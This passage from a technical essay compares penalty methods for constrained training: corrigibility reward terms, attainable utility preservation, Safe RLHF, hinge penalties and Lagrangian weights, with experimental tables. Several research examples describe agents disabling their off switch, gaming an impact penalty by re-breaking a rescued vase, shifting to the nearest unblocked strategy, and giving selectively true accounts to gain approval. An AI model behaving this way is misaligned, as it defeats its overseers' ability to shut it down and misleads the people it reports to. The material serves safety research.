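Nayebi also proves that no single reward stream can make agents corrigible throughout a class of environments that includes ones where the agent can rewrite its own reward. Nayebi's proposed weighted sum of five terms is also a single number, so this result seems to rule it out. Nayebi replies that the gaps between the weights make the safety terms strictly dominate a bounded task reward. That is right for the one-round game, but the result there depends as much on the terms rewarding waiting directly, and on the short list of moves not including rewriting the reward, as on the weight gaps.

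To handle very small violations, Nayebi suggests rounding the measured impact up to the next multiple of some step. With a step of 0.1, an impact of 0.0001 counts as 0.1, so an α₄ of 21 is enough again. But a trivial side effect then incurs a penalty of 2.1, more than the full range of task reward. If every useful action has some trivial effect, the agent will prefer a useless action that has none.

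Nayebi's alternative ignores impact up to a margin τ and penalizes only the excess. An agent that gains from impact will use this tolerance. The original difficulty also remains for moves with impact just above τ, where the excess can again be tiny, unless no such moves are possible.

A corrigible agent can also do harm. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit to the human are logically independent, since an agent that always asks permission will carry out a damaging action if the human always approves. The optimal agent's expected task reward is at least zero if the overseer refuses whenever going ahead has a lower expected benefit than shutting down, and if immediate shutdown isn't itself harmful on average.

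Nayebi says that the results do not depend on any model architecture and are not a ready-made solution for current language models. Nayebi leaves to later work the problem of learning the five terms well enough.

### Learning the order directly

A designer could also try to avoid weights by training an agent on several rewards in order of importance. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) do this in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, where they argue that in general there is no straightforward single reward for a task with strict priorities. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) identifies a condition under which no single reward can represent such priorities.

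An agent that gives safety strict priority refuses any task reward that raises the probability of a violation, even by one in a billion. With any finite weight on safety, the agent will accept a small enough increase in risk in exchange for a fixed gain. But an agent with strict priority may never get to its task, because it can nearly always reduce a risk a little further. Nayebi's terms largely avoid this problem because they score only the current round. Waiting earns the full deference score with certainty, so the agent can then consider the lower-priority terms.

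In one of Skalse and colleagues' methods, the agent estimates the long-run value of each action separately for each reward. It keeps the actions whose value on the first reward is within τ of the best, and chooses among those by the second reward. They prove that this converges to the strict order if τ is positive but smaller than the smallest difference in value between any two actions, so the smallest violation matters here too. They concede that this difference generally can't be known in advance. If τ is too large, the agent can lose up to τ/(1 − γ) on its most important reward, or up to 1 when τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99.

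Their other method maximizes each reward while keeping the more important ones within τ of their best values. It enforces these limits with Lagrange multipliers that it adjusts during training. The tolerance τ ensures that some choice meets the limits with room to spare, as Slater's condition requires, and it shrinks during training. The method starts from a strict order of rewards but still uses the multipliers as weights, which the algorithm sets instead of the designer.

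### Attainable utility preservation

Nayebi's low-impact term is a version of *attainable utility preservation*, a method Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed in *Conservative Agency* (2019). They wanted to stop agents from causing damage that their reward functions don't cover, such as breaking a vase on the way to a goal. Because listing every kind of damage is impractical, their method gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and penalizes it for changing how well it could achieve them, as breaking a vase does for any goal that involves vases.

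With a penalty weight w (λ in the paper), the agent's reward for an action is

task reward − w × (total change in attainable value) / (total attainable value if it does nothing).

The penalty measures change relative to doing nothing for that step, and it counts both increases and decreases. The implicit limit on change is zero, so this linear penalty is also a hinge penalty. A large enough weight would rule out all measured change, including the change needed to do the task.

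Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small gridworlds. In most of them, the agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square. The default weight was 0.67. In a world where the careless route pushes a crate irreversibly into a corner, small weights did not prevent this side effect. At weights above 1, the agent never reached the goal in any world that had one.

The cutoff at 1 follows from the ratio formula. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent can no longer achieve any of its auxiliary goals. The measured change therefore equals the total attainable value, which makes the fraction 1 and the reward for finishing 1 − w. Any weight above 1 makes finishing worse than doing nothing.

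A weight below that cutoff can be useful because avoiding damage reduces the agent's return so little in these worlds. The agent's discount factor was 0.996, so a two-step detour would reduce the value of the goal by less than 1%. A weight well below 1 can make the penalty for damage larger than this loss and still leave the goal worth reaching.

Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something effective. As the weight falls, the first plan to become worthwhile is the one with the most task reward per unit of measured impact. If that plan is acceptable, the designer can stop there, before more damaging plans become worthwhile. Turner and colleagues also prove that multiplying the task reward by a constant requires multiplying the weight by the same constant to keep the same behaviour.

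One gridworld tested whether the agent would disable its off switch. The version of the method that learned without a model of its environment left the switch alone only at weights above 1, where the goal was no longer worth reaching anyway. At lower weights the penalty was too small because it compared disabling the switch now with disabling it one step later, rather than with being shut down. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, worth 1 per step. Disabling the switch now gives a value of 250 and disabling it at the next step gives 249, so the agent is penalized for a change of 1. Compared with being shut down, the change would be 250. A version that looked several steps ahead used shutdown as the comparison and passed the test at the default weight.

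### Impact penalties in other tests

An earlier impact penalty, in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), reduced the agent's reward when it made states of its environment harder to reach. The researchers tuned the weight separately for each penalty and each gridworld, choosing the value with the best average performance. This is a reasonable way to compare penalties at their best, but it doesn't show that a weight chosen in one environment will work in another.

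*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) tested a simple impact penalty at several weights in larger environments, where agents create or remove patterns on a grid. Over 100 test levels per task, the penalty almost always reduced task performance, and no weight was clearly best. In these environments, the designer had to choose a trade-off because no range of weights prevented side effects without reducing task performance.

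*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) reported better results with attainable utility preservation. The agent needed only a single randomly generated auxiliary goal to complete its task and avoid many side effects, with modest overhead. This is still weaker than an exact penalty, which would allow no side effects. These results all come from small simulated worlds and from agents far less capable than current ones. Current agents might find options that the tests never included.

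### The best option without a charge

No weight can stop an optimizer from taking the best option that the penalty doesn't cover, as with the reservoir's unmetered pipe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this problem the "nearest unblocked strategy". After designers block one harmful plan, the optimizer often moves to a similar plan that the block doesn't cover, while the designers' records show perfect compliance.

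In one gridworld test, Turner and colleagues rewarded the agent for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt that was about to carry it off the edge. Some variants of the impact penalty compared the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted. The vase would then have broken, so these variants counted an intact vase as a continuing impact. Agents with these penalties rescued the vase, collected the reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step removed the incentive to put it back.

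Another variant penalized only decreases in what the agent could achieve. The agent disabled its off switch, since staying on increased what it could achieve and so was not penalized.

Nayebi's agent has similar freedom in choosing its messages. The truthfulness term measures whether each statement is true, and Nayebi relies on the low-impact term to block true but misleading statements that lead to irreversible outcomes. Suppose the outcome is reversible and has no measured impact, and the task reward is 1 if the human approves the action and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the human approves half the time after a full account of the action's drawbacks, and 90% of the time after a true account that omits them. The selective account has an expected task reward of 0.9 instead of 0.5 and the same score on every safety term, so the agent sends it under any weights that satisfy the three conditions.

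## Training experiments with fixed and self-adjusting weights

A designer who can't calculate the shadow price can let the training program search for it. The penalty stays linear, but the program raises its weight while the model violates the limit and lowers it while there is slack. Mathematicians call this dual ascent, and machine learning researchers usually call it the Lagrangian method.

### How the weight finds the shadow price

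After each measurement, the program applies the rule

new weight = max(0, old weight + η × (measured quantity − limit)),

where η is a *step size* that the designer chooses. Suppose the reservoir's owner charges the agent for every unit it draws and revises the charge each day. On the first day the weight is 0 and the agent draws 10, which is 6 over the limit. With a step size of 0.5, the owner raises the weight to 3. The agent then draws 7, and the weight rises to 4.5. Each revision halves the remaining distance to the shadow price of 6, although the owner knows nothing about the agent's reward.

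The weight stops changing only when the agent draws exactly 4, or when the weight is zero and there is slack. These are the two cases of complementary slackness. If no choice satisfies the limit, the weight keeps growing, which Ramirez and colleagues consider a useful warning sign. They also point out that a fixed weight is the special case with a step size of zero.

### Why the weight can oscillate

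A large step size makes the owner overreact. The table shows how much water the agent draws each day.

| Day | Step size 0.5 | Step size 1.5 | Step size 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 4 | 4.75 | 3.25 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 4.38 | 4.38 | 6.25 |
| 6 | 4.19 | 3.81 | 0.63 |

At a step size of 1.5, the draw swings from one side of the limit to the other, but the swings shrink. At any step size above 2, they don't die out.

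Even a small step size can cause oscillation if the agent adapts slowly, as a neural network does. Suppose that every unit of water is worth 6 and the agent changes its draw a little at a time. While it draws more than the limit of 4, the weight keeps rising. Once the weight passes 6, the agent starts to cut back, but it is still over the limit, so the weight rises further. By the time the draw is back at 4, the weight is at its peak, and the agent keeps cutting. The same thing then happens in reverse. With very small steps, the cycle neither grows nor shrinks. Diminishing returns would make the cycle die out, and increasing returns would make it grow.

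The trouble is that the weight depends on the sum of past excesses and responds too late to the current one. *Damping* adds a term for the current excess:

weight applied = accumulated weight + κ × current excess.

The penalty weight now rises as soon as the agent crosses the limit, and the extra weight disappears as the agent returns. With constant returns, any positive κ makes the cycle die out if the steps are small. With increasing returns, κ has to be larger than the rate at which the marginal reward rises. The extra term is the slope of a squared penalty, and Ramirez and colleagues note that damped updates of this kind are equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian method. In their cosine example, where no linear penalty with a fixed weight works, damped updates led to the right answer at all eight caps they tried.

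Damping adds another number to tune. In neural network training, the weight also tends to fluctuate instead of settling, because the program estimates the excess from small batches of data.

### Twenty fixed weights and twenty step sizes

Ramirez and colleagues compared the two approaches on a small classification task. They trained a linear model to sort 400 points in a plane into two classes of equal size, while requiring its average predicted probability of class 0 to be at least 70%. Only half the points belong to class 0, so the model has to give up accuracy to meet the requirement. Without the requirement, its average predicted probability of class 0 is 50%, and it classifies 99.75% of the points correctly.

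They trained the model with 20 fixed weights: zero, and 19 values spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.0001 to 100. They then used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a self-adjusting weight. These are some of the results:

| Value | As a fixed weight: probability | Accuracy | As a step size: probability | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 50.0% | 99.75% | 59.6% | 96.25% |
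| 0.1 | 50.2% | 99.75% | 70.0% | 84.25% |
| 1 | 54.2% | 99.50% | 70.0% | 84.25% |
| 2.15 | 75.0% | 74.00% | 70.0% | 84.25% |
| 10 | 95.0% | 50.00% | 70.0% | 84.25% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 50.00% | 70.0% | 84.25% |

None of the fixed weights came within a percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest left the probability too low, and the other six raised it to 75% or more. With the self-adjusting weight, 15 of the 20 step sizes reached the target. The five that missed were zero, which never changes the weight, and the four smallest positive values, which changed it too slowly to reach the target within 10,000 training steps. The fixed weight that came closest to the target while satisfying the requirement gave 74% accuracy, ten points below the self-adjusting weight.

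The spacing of the grid explains part of this result. The self-adjusting weight settled at 1.83, between the neighbouring grid values 1 and 2.15, and Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might well find a working fixed weight in that gap. A straight line through the results at 1.83 and 2.15 puts weights from about 1.77 to 1.89 within one point of the target. This rough estimate suggests that the range of usable fixed weights is narrow, while the range of usable step sizes covers more than four orders of magnitude.

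A designer could also use a hinge penalty on the shortfall below 70%. Ramirez and colleagues did not test one, and their criticism doesn't apply to it. If the hinge's threshold were close to 1.83, all six weights that overshot with a linear penalty would be large enough to make the hinge penalty exact. Training might still be unstable with the largest weights, since a steep kink can make gradient descent jump back and forth across the limit. The experiment therefore supports self-adjusting weights over fixed linear penalties, but not over hinge penalties.

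### Seven runs to find one weight

The second experiment trained a small neural network to recognize handwritten digits with at most 50% of its connections active. Ramirez and colleagues tried one penalty weight that was too low and one that was too high, then repeatedly tested the midpoint of the remaining range on a logarithmic scale. They stopped when the share of active connections was within one percentage point of 50%.

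| Run | Fixed weight | Active connections | Training accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% | 99.97% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% | 99.97% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% | 99.96% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% | 100.00% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% | 100.00% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% | 99.99% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% | 99.99% |

The search took seven full training runs. Ramirez and colleagues cite earlier work that solved the same problem in one run with a self-adjusting weight. A run with a self-adjusting weight took 8.30 minutes, compared with 8.17 for a fixed weight, so avoiding even a few runs saves far more time than the self-adjustment adds.

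But the table doesn't show that the search was worth doing. Ramirez and colleagues warn that too high a weight makes the network sparser than necessary and hurts performance. Yet the second run, with only a quarter of its connections active, was as accurate on the training data as the first. A designer who only wanted an accurate network under the 50% limit could have stopped there. The seventh run exceeds the limit by half a percentage point and counts as a success only because of the tolerance. The classification task is better evidence that a badly chosen weight does harm, because there the limit and the accuracy conflict.

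### A stated limit as a claim

Ramirez and colleagues' third argument against fixed weights would hold even if tuning took no effort. A model either meets a limit such as "the fairness gap must be zero" or violates it, so other people can check the model and object if it fails. A weight of 0.3 on the fairness gap gives them no such test, so a team can quietly lower the weight and report only the model's accuracy.

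They concede that fixed weights are convenient and often give acceptable models, but argue that a model with an acceptable trade-off may still violate the constraint. They also address the objection that constrained training can oscillate or diverge. They reply that training with a fixed penalty involves the same noisy, non-convex problem, and that the difficulty merely shifts to choosing the weight.

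The first reply is convincing for requirements that really are non-negotiable. But accountability may not require a particular training method, because the most important thing is that someone states the limit and measures the result. A team can publish a limit, train with any penalty, and test the finished model against the limit. A hinge penalty also includes the limit in its formula, though readers would still need to know the weight.

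### Finding the multiplier for a language model

Developers commonly train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which rewards responses that a *reward model* predicts people will like. *Safe RLHF* (2023) added a separate *cost model* that scores harm, with positive scores for harmful responses and negative scores for safe ones. The original aim was to make every response safe. Because that is hard to guarantee, the method instead limits the *average* cost and enforces this limit with a self-adjusting weight.

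Much of the later work keeps the average limit but finds the multiplier differently. It exploits a term that RLHF normally includes, the *KL divergence*, which penalizes the trained model for moving away from the response probabilities of a reference model. Let β be the weight on this term. For any weight w on harm, the ideal trained model gives each response a probability proportional to

reference probability × exp((reward − w × cost) / β).

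Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, and the reference model gives each half the time. The detailed response has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, and the cautious one has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. With β = 1 and no penalty for harm (w = 0), the ideal model gives the detailed response 73% of the time, for an average cost of 0.46. At w = 0.5, the two responses are equally likely and the average cost is 0. If the limit on average cost is 0, the multiplier is therefore 0.5.

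We can also find it by minimizing the dual function g from the first section, which here is

g(w) = β × ln(average of exp((reward − w × cost) / β)),

where the average is over the reference model's responses. This function is convex and involves only one unknown, so a program can minimize it using samples from the reference model, before training anything. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) takes this approach, first finding the multiplier and then training the model once with that weight. A real network can't represent every set of response probabilities, however, so the trained model may miss the limit even if the multiplier is right.

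*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the same idea without retraining the model. In its simplest version, the model writes several responses and a program picks the one with the highest reward after subtracting a weighted penalty for harm. This performed best among the tested methods that leave the model unchanged, and it came close to those that fine-tune it. The weight solves the problem of keeping average harm under a limit only when the program scores whole responses. Using the same weight to steer the model word by word is a rule of thumb.

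Some methods still adjust the weight during training. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) does this while training directly on pairs of better and worse responses. The method doesn't require knowing the multiplier in advance, and it trains two models instead of Safe RLHF's three.

*DisCO* (2025) also sets a limit, in this case on how far a reasoning model moves from its previous version in each update. A standard KL penalty always pulls the model back, whereas *DisCO* penalizes only movement beyond the limit, so the model can learn freely within it. Because the penalty is the square of the excess, it has no kink and would normally leave a small violation.

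### When safe responses pay for harmful ones

In the two-response example, the model gives the harmful response half the time, yet the average cost is exactly at the limit because the harmful response's cost of 1 cancels the cautious response's −1. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". In their example, a model's responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, well within a limit of 0, but the second response is harmful.

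The Lagrangian rewards lowering an answer's harm score even when the score is already below the limit. Because the limit applies only to the average, training can make a harmless answer even more cautious to offset a harmful answer that users like. The resulting model can be too timid on some prompts and too permissive on others.

To see whether this happens in training, Peng and colleagues started with prompts on which Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, already met the average limit even though nearly half its responses were unsafe. After training with Safe RLHF's average limit, about a third of the responses in each batch of 128 were still unsafe, compared with only a few when they limited each response separately.

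### A hinge penalty on each response

RePO, a method from Peng and colleagues, penalizes each response by max(0, cost), then averages the penalties. Safe responses contribute zero instead of a negative number, so they can't offset harmful ones. The average is zero only if the model never gives a harmful response.

With one hinge per prompt, the inequality that Wang and colleagues proved applies to each prompt separately. If rewards and violations are both averages over prompts, a weight shared by all prompts has to exceed the highest shadow price of any prompt. Exceeding the shadow price of a limit on the average violation isn't enough, because harmful answers to a few prompts may earn a much larger reward.

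In the two-response example, the hinge penalizes only the detailed response, so the ideal model gives it e^(1−w) times as often as the cautious one. The detailed response appears 1.8% of the time at w = 5 and 0.012% of the time at w = 10, but no finite weight eliminates it. Any weight above 1 would do so if there were no KL term. The KL term makes the benefit per unit of added probability grow without limit as the response's probability approaches zero, so the threshold is infinite, as in the earlier problem of maximizing x subject to x² ≤ 0. This makes little practical difference if β is small. At β = 0.05, the value Peng and colleagues used, a weight of 1.5 already reduces the detailed response to about 0.005%.

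RePO starts its weight, w, at 1 and raises it in proportion to the average violation. The violation is never negative, so the weight never falls, and without a cap it would keep rising as long as any sampled response were harmful. Peng and colleagues capped it at 15 for Alpaca-7B and 80 for a smaller model, Llama 3.2-3B. Their program also divides the objective for harmful responses by 1 + w, so raising w mostly removes the reward from those responses rather than increasing the penalty without limit. The program therefore doesn't implement the theoretical hinge exactly.

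The table compares the results. The cost model judged responses to one set of test prompts, and GPT-4o, a commercial language model, judged responses to a mostly different set. Helpfulness is the change in average reward from the starting model.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o | Helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
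| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

After Safe RLHF training, Llama's average cost was almost 7 below the limit, yet nearly a quarter of its responses were unsafe according to the same cost model. RePO did better on both safety and helpfulness. Peng and colleagues attribute the improvement to the hinge, but the models they compared also differed in other ways. Their Safe RLHF version of Alpaca was an existing public release, and their two Llama runs used different learning rates. They also kept the weight in the Safe RLHF run on Llama at 1 or above, so it continued to push costs down even when the average was below the limit, whereas a purely self-adjusting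 weight would have fallen towards zero.

### A hinge penalty on the average

A hinge applied after averaging still allows safety compensation, in which safe responses offset unsafe ones. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, use a fixed weight on max(0, average cost − limit). They chose the average because they expected a limit on each response to turn training into a brittle search for the worst violation. RePO avoids this by averaging the separate violations instead of penalizing only the largest.

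Pandit and colleagues offer a proof that if every reward lies between −R and R, a weight of R/ε keeps the average cost within ε of the limit, but the weight may have to be 2R/ε, because moving from the worst reward to the best gains 2R. They also prove that the penalized optimum earns at least as much reward as the best feasible model. They present this as an advantage, but the penalized optimum can earn more only by exceeding the cost limit.

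Their formula, R/ε, requires an ever larger weight as ε shrinks, but the theorems from earlier sections give a better result. If we ignore the KL term and allow any set of response probabilities, the problem is convex. Suppose some model's average cost is below the limit by s. The shadow price is then at most 2R/s, so any larger weight removes the violation entirely. With R = 10 and s = 0.5, any weight above 40 is enough, whereas R/ε gives 1,000 for ε = 0.01.

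Pandit and colleagues tried several weights and picked one that balanced helpfulness and safety, without using either bound. Ramirez and colleagues criticize this kind of tuning. Human judges preferred the resulting model to the Safe RLHF model for harmlessness on 677 of 1,172 prompts and the Safe RLHF model on 455, with 40 ties. For helpfulness, they preferred the new model on 602 prompts and the Safe RLHF model on 503, with 67 ties. The new model also used a different cost model, so these results don't show how much the hinge contributed.

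### New prompts and faulty cost models

Every method here enforces the limit using data available during training. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a model can satisfy the limit on its training data but violate it in use, though they add that fixed penalties have the same weakness. Their classification experiment can't test this, because it reports the probability and the accuracy only for the 400 training points.

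Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to satisfy its limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) uses a framework that provides guarantees with a stated probability. The logic is similar to testing a product on a sample. If 300 fresh responses contain no violation, we can be 95% confident that the violation rate is below about 1%, provided that future prompts resemble the ones in the test. That condition doesn't hold when people deliberately search for prompts that break the model.

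A larger sample doesn't help if the cost model is wrong. Pandit and colleagues had the Safe RLHF model answer 1,000 prompts. The original Safe RLHF cost model rated only 94 of the responses as safe. Humans judged at least 714 to be safe, and the cost model had wrongly flagged at least 628 of those. In other tests, it wrongly flagged a response that told a novelist to call a locksmith. Pandit and colleagues blame the cost model's sensitivity to keywords and the way it learned from comparisons. When annotators rank two harmless responses, training raises the cost assigned to the lower-ranked one. Five responses give ten such comparisons but only five labels of "safe" or "unsafe", so the comparisons can outweigh the labels.

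These results are hard to reconcile with Peng and colleagues' finding that the original Safe RLHF cost model rated 90.6% of the Safe RLHF model's responses as safe. Different prompts may explain some of the gap, but the same model met the limit 9% of the time in one test and 91% in another, so results from one test poorly predict how it will behave elsewhere.

Pandit and colleagues' cost model rated 786 of the 1,000 responses as safe, and humans judged 72 of those to be unsafe. When a cost model scores a safe response as harmful, the trained model becomes needlessly cautious, and a larger weight makes this worse. When it scores a harmful response as safe, a hinge on each response applies no penalty, whatever the weight. The same error does more damage if the limit applies to the average cost, because the low score brings down the average and leaves room for other violations.

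## Reinforcement learning experiments with exact penalties

The language models in the last section received one score per response. A simulated robot or car acts hundreds of times in a row, so designers usually limit its total cost over a whole run, or *episode*.

An agent's *policy* π is its rule for choosing actions, which can be random. Let R(π) be the policy's expected total reward and C(π) its expected total cost, such as the number of steps it spends in a danger zone. (Most algorithms count later rewards and costs slightly less than earlier ones.) The limit is a budget d on C(π). With a hinge penalty, the agent maximizes

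R(π) − w × max(0, C(π) − d).

### Why a charge at every step is different

A simpler approach subtracts w times the cost from the reward at every step. Over an episode, these penalties add up to w C(π), so the agent maximizes R(π) − w C(π). The total penalty is linear in C(π) and doesn't depend on the budget.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route, with a reward of 30 and a cost of 50, or a slow route, with a reward of 10 and no cost. If it takes the fast route with probability p, its expected reward is 10 + 20p and its expected cost is 50p. With a budget of 25, the best feasible policy has p = 0.5 and an expected reward of 20. The shadow price is 20/50 = 0.4.

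With a linear charge below 0.4, the robot always takes the fast route and uses twice its budget, while above 0.4 it always takes the slow route and uses none. At exactly 0.4, every p gives the same score. The hinge penalty makes the robot choose p = 0.5 at any weight above 0.4. Half its episodes still use 50, because the budget limits only the average.

The linear charge fails here because returns are constant, which is typical of these problems. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* describes the standard way to see this, which is to choose how often the agent is in each situation and takes each action, rather than choosing a policy directly. Total reward and total cost are both linear in these frequencies, so if the agent could use any policy, the problem would be convex and the weight would only have to exceed the multiplier. However, a neural network can't represent every policy,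 and the problem is usually not convex in the network's parameters.

*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment on a task whose reward already included a linear penalty. The agent gained 1 for each apple it collected and lost 1 for each bomb, and the limit was 0.5 bombs per episode. Despite the penalty, an agent trained on this reward alone exceeded the limit.

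With a budget of zero, the linear and hinge penalties are the same, as with the ban on unsafe responses. Autonomous driving comes close to this case. In *SafeRL-Kit*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) give a simulated car a cost of 1 whenever it collides or leaves the road, and aim for zero cost. Their exact penalty method uses a limit of 0.1 and a weight of 5, and they report that it is surprisingly effective and robust.

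### Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization

P3O, the algorithm in Zhang, Shen and colleagues' paper, adds a hinge penalty to *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a widely used training method. PPO collects episodes and estimates each action's *advantage*, how much better that action is than the policy's average choice in the same situation. It then makes actions with a high advantage more likely, in small steps. P3O estimates advantages for cost as well as for reward. Before each update, it adds the current excess over the budget to the likely change in cost from the update, and penalizes the total if it is positive.

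Zhang and colleagues prove that this penalty is exact if the weight is at least as large as the largest multiplier. The theorem covers a single update, and each update is a new problem with new multipliers, so a fixed weight has to be large enough for every update in training. As before, the weight should be strictly larger than the largest multiplier to rule out ties. The proof also relies on the saddle-point inequality, which can fail for a neural network.

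P3O estimates advantages from the old policy's episodes, so the estimates become unreliable if the new policy is very different. P3O therefore uses PPO's *clipping*, which removes the benefit of changing an action's probability by more than 20%. It takes the lower of the clipped and unclipped estimates for reward, and the higher of the two for cost.

Some error remains, and a larger weight magnifies it. In the worst case, the error in the penalized objective is proportional to

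(1 + w × number of limits) × √δ,

where δ measures how far the new policy is from the old one. With one limit, raising the weight from 20 to 200 makes this bound almost ten times larger. To compensate, δ would have to be about 90 times smaller, so the policy would have to change much more slowly.

Zhang and colleagues describe two ways to set the weight. One is to start low and raise it at every step, up to a maximum. The other, which they used in their experiments, is to rescale the advantages to a standard deviation of about 1 and fix the weight at 20 for every task.

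The main results compare P3O against a method with a self-adjusting weight and against constrained policy optimization (CPO), which replaces the limit with a straight-line approximation at each update. In AntCircle, a four-legged robot earns reward for running around a large circle but incurs a cost outside a narrow safe region. PointGather is the task with apples and bombs. The figures are averages over five runs.

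| Task | Measure | P3O | Self-adjusting weight | CPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AntCircle | Reward | 253.9 | 189.8 | 214.5 |
| AntCircle | Cost (budget 50) | 46.2 | 27.7 | 57.7 |
| PointGather | Reward | 4.57 | 3.49 | 3.11 |
| PointGather | Cost (budget 0.5) | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.73 |

In AntCircle, the self-adjusting weight left almost half the budget unused, while P3O used most of that remainder to earn more reward. In PointGather, P3O earned 31% more reward at nearly the same cost, although its average cost was slightly over the budget. Zhang and colleagues also report that P3O's results were stable over a wide range of weights, as the theorem would suggest.

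A third task had separate budgets for two kinds of obstacle. When the penalty covered only one kind, the agent kept to that budget but exceeded the other. With a hinge penalty for each kind, it met both budgets but earned less reward.

### Approaching the budget gradually

P3O applies no penalty until the agent reaches its budget, which may happen early in training. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* argues that this can trap the agent in a poor policy, because the best feasible policy may lie elsewhere along the limit. Its algorithm, C3PO, moves the hinge inwards so that in each update the agent can use only a fixed share of its remaining slack without penalty.

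The experiments set that share at 5%. If the agent uses its full allowance every time, about half its slack remains after 14 updates and less than 1% after 100. The agent can still get arbitrarily close to the budget, so the final optimum is the same in theory. If the share is 100%, or if the agent is already over budget, C3PO is identical to P3O.

The table shows results on eight simulated tasks with a budget of 25, again averaged over five runs. Each cell gives the reward and then the cost.

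| Task | C3PO | P3O | Self-adjusting weight | No limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 3,043 / 15.0 | 3,122 / 21.2 | 3,210 / 28.9 | 5,402 / 887 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,458 / 13.3 | 3,020 / 27.0 | 3,033 / 23.2 | 6,583 / 976 |
| Humanoid | 5,389 / 1.2 | 5,492 / 4.2 | 5,814 / 12.7 | 6,138 / 783 |
| Hopper | 1,674 / 9.9 | 1,633 / 14.6 | 240 / 38.8 | 1,810 / 435 |
| CarButton | 2.3 / 53.4 | 0.2 / 40.9 | 0.3 / 39.2 | 18.2 / 378 |
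| PointGoal | 23.8 / 37.9 | 5.7 / 17.1 | 9.4 / 22.5 | 26.6 / 50.7 |
| RacecarCircle | 25.9 / 5.0 | 0.9 / 13.1 | 30.9 / 31.7 | 40.8 / 200 |
| PointPush | 4.5 / 20.2 | 0.7 / 14.1 | 0.6 / 18.2 | 0.9 / 42.9 |

According to the paper, C3PO earns more reward and keeps to the budget more strictly than earlier penalty methods. The table supports the claim about reward better than the claim about the budget. C3PO earned more than P3O on five of the eight tasks, but each exceeded the budget on two. The method with a self-adjusting weight exceeded it on four.

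By complementary slackness, if a looser cost limit would allow a higher reward, the optimal policy uses its whole budget. In RacecarCircle, P3O used about half its budget and got almost no reward. C3PO used a fifth and got a reward of 25.9, while CPO got 29.8 at a cost of 23.1. So neither of the penalty methods, P3O and C3PO, had found the optimum. The theorem gives both the same optimum, but their results differed greatly because they took different paths through training.

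### Correcting a self-adjusting weight

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, start from a self-adjusting weight and try to speed up its response. Their algorithm, also called CSPO, adds damping through a squared penalty on the current excess. What is new is that CSPO adjusts the correction to how steeply the cost changes with the network's parameters:

weight applied = self-adjusting weight + α × excess / (steepness)².

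If the cost changes steeply, a small step gets the agent back within the budget, and a strong correction would overshoot. If the cost changes slowly, the correction must be stronger. α is the share of the excess that each correction is meant to remove, and the experiments set it to 0.3 for navigation tasks and 0.85 for running tasks. CSPO is not an exact penalty method, since it relies on the self-adjusting weight to find the multiplier.

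The table shows five of the nine tasks, all with a budget of 25. Recovery is the average number of training epochs the agent took to get back within budget after exceeding it.

| Task | CSPO: reward / cost | Recovery | Self-adjusting weight: reward / cost | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 3,232 / 24.5 | 5.2 | 3,134 / 24.3 | 14.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,008 / 15.5 | 8.2 | 1,841 / 24.6 | 26.3 |
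| Hopper | 1,692 / 7.1 | 2.3 | 607 / 22.6 | 20.7 |
| CarGoal | 27.1 / 24.0 | 4.2 | 27.7 / 26.8 | 7.2 |
| PointGoal | 23.8 / 23.7 | 3.1 | 21.8 / 22.0 | 7.1 |

On all nine tasks, CSPO stayed within the budget and recovered faster than the plain self-adjusting weight. Some of that gain comes from damping in general. An augmented Lagrangian method without the steepness adjustment recovered faster than CSPO on three of the running tasks, though it earned less reward there.

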